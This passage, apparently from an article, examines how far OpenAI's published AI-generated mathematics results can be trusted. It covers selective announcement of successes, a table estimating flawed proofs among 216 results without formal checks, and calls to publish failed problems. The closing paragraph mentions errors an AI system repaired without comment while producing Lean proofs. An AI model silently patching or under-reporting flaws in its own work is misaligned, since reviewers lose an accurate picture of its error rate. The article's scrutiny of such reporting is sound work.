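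OpenAI could choose which successes to announce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described the August results as a selection, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time that the company had not reported how many problems it had spent money on without solving. Each of the ten theorems had a Lean proof, so the omission did not make them doubtful, but the number of failures matters a great deal when results have no such proof.

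International Business Times reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the 722 manuscripts it considered significant enough. If the 42 per cent applies to the 372 groups, about 156 of them have Lean proofs and 216 do not, so the 216 come from roughly 3,844 problems that the model did not solve with a formally checked proof. Suppose the model wrote something that looked like a finished proof for every one of these problems, and OpenAI then tried to weed out the bad ones. The share of flawed results among the 216 depends on how many bad proofs got through:

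| Bad proofs that get past the screening | Flawed results among the 216 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 88% |

If the model produced a great many bad proofs, hardly any of the 216 would be good, even if screening stopped 95 per cent of the bad ones. The proportion of good proofs may be far higher if the model openly gave up on most of the problems it could not solve, because there were then far fewer bad proofs to screen out. We cannot tell from the number of published results which of these happened.

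Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. The company has released statistics on how many problems the model attempted and summaries of some of its reasoning, but not the prompts. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions, because those questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, even a complete list of failures would be hard to interpret, because the questions could be skewed towards ones the model can answer.

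The most useful figure would be the share of manuscripts OpenAI considered finished that turned out to have a real gap when someone tried to formalise them. If 10 of the first 300 had gaps, for example, readers could start from an error rate of about 3 per cent for similar unchecked manuscripts. The count would have to include errors that the AI system repaired without comment while producing a Lean proof, because similar errors in the unchecked manuscripts have not been repaired.
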